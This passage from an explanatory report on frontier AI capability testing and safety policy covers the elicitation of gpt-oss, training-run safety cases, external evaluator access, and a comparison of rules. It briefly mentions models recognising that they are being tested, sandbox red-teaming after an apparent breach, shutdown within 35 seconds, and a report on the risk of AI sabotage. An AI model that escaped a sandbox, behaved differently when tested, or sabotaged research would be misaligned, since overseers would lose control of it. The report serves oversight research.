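2. They trained it on biology problems with a web browser. Because it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in real protocols for it to find.
3. They made a separate version for hacking and trained it on competition puzzles, keeping the professional-level ones for the final test.
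4. They compared the results with those of other published models and of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold.

The released version of the model scored zero on one biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model beat the human experts. An assessor who relied on the released version would have missed this ability.

But the model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own other biology tests, and on that one it was one point ahead. Even after training aimed at finding errors in protocols, it fell short of the experts. On tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3. Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not help. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

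This is a well-supported case of ruling out a capability, because the testers removed the refusals, used OpenAI's best training methods and had a specific attacker in mind. The conclusion still depends on OpenAI's verdict about o3 being correct. The margin in biology may have been thin, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High the month before. Wallace and colleagues also tried better harnesses only briefly, and only for hacking, so later users may find better ones.

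OpenAI also argued that the release added little risk because other published models scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably underestimates their abilities and overstates the added risk. But the argument addresses only added risk, and it would hold just as well if all the models were dangerous.

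### Checks during training and before internal use

In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied the behaviour of models from smaller runs and checked its safeguards. It did this to catch problems earlier than a pre-release test would. Smaller runs can reveal an ability before a larger run strengthens it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new levels of capability bring complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had proposed in 2024 that developers should justify training a system as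 well as releasing it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers would use partly trained versions of a model to attack the sandbox and find gaps before a stronger version did. They would also track how often the model recognises tests and set limits beyond which the training run could not continue. By attacking its own sandbox this way, OpenAI might have found the flaws that made the Hugging Face attack possible.

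Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give the research side a reason to take the work seriously, but everyone with a veto would still work for OpenAI.

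It is too early to know whether these safety cases prevent incidents. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for those later stages. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and no longer connects the training environment for its frontier models to the live internet. These protections are useful partly because they don't depend on a correct estimate of the model's ability, although someone still has to notice that something is wrong.

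### Outside evaluators with inside access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their results less reliable.

Outside testers may also be unable to publish what they find. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 as well as the candidates for release. Testers who worked independently on the released model could publish without OpenAI's approval, but those who tested it before release needed approval. This limited their freedom to warn the public before release, when a warning would have been most useful.

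Anthropic's policy has stronger terms for outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their own assessment. But a full review is required only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and has removed important information from the public report, or if a trust that helps govern the company asks for one. So if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it has no automatic duty to have outsiders check that conclusion. Anthropic has let METR review its reports even when it had not concluded that a model crossed the threshold.

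An evaluation helps only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that it attributed to the finding.

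Companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the warnings, since a company may fix a problem without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. But outsiders can't verify a private fix. The Belfer Center found documented policy responses from governments to only 40 of 211 findings in a broader group, and only one involved binding action. The study proposes formal duties to respond and follow up, like those in food, drugs and transport.

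### What current rules require

These practices are only partly compulsory. The next table shows when the main company policies and laws call for tests or risk assessments, and what follows if a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability.

| Rules | When they call for tests or assessments | If the developer cannot rule out the capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | For a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Anthropic publishes its analysis, but promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
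| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Before release, and during development for the Critical level | OpenAI has sometimes applied the safeguards for High as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | At regular intervals, with alert thresholds below the dangerous levels | The company assesses how close the model is and plans a response |
| EU code of practice | Before release and at chosen points during development | The developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, after allowing for a safety margin |
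| California's SB 53 | Before or at release, with regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | The law sets no automatic ban, but large developers must follow the frameworks they publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. METR's guide for laboratory staff on these rules also includes SB 315, an Illinois measure for frontier developers.

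In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises the leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

Until it rewrote its policy in 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a model that crosses its AI research threshold only if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It says it may also pause in other cases. It argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is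 better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow. But the consequences of finding a model dangerous are now less predictable.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

People disagree about what to do when tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous.

One policy is to require safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. The best argument for it is that safeguards are expensive and block useful work, so developers should apply them where there is evidence of danger. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin. If all developers used the same thresholds, a careful company could also add safeguards without falling behind its rivals. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for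 mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these rules would include evaluations a model has to pass before release. This policy works if the tests are accurate and the safeguards are ready in time. It would have avoided the needless delay of GPT-2, but it would have left OpenAI less prepared for GPT-6 Astra.

Another policy is to assume that a model is dangerous until its developer shows that it isn't. This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows most about the model and keeps that company from benefiting from a weak test. The policy also avoids relying on verdicts that have become too subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to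 do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

The objection is that nobody can prove inability with certainty, so a strict version of the policy would restrict harmless models forever. A more practical version would apply the presumption only to models within the safety margin. A model at one-eighth of a dangerous horizon might need safeguards now if those safeguards take ten months to build, while one at a thousandth would not. For irreversible harms, this seems a better default than waiting for a model to reach the threshold.

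Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience before capability tests. Their best argument is that society can strengthen its defences without knowing exactly what any model can do. The same defences protect people from human attackers, from untested models and from released models that nobody can withdraw. For example, working backups make a hospital safer even if every AI developer has misjudged what its model can do.

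Resilience can't replace testing. Governments and companies have to decide which defences to build first, since some take years, and tests can help them choose. Better defences outside a laboratory also do little to stop a model that sabotages research inside it. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the company promises to identify the most worrying ways that someone could make them and advise policymakers on early detection. That advice would be more useful before a model reaches the threshold, because laboratories and public health agencies need time to act on it.
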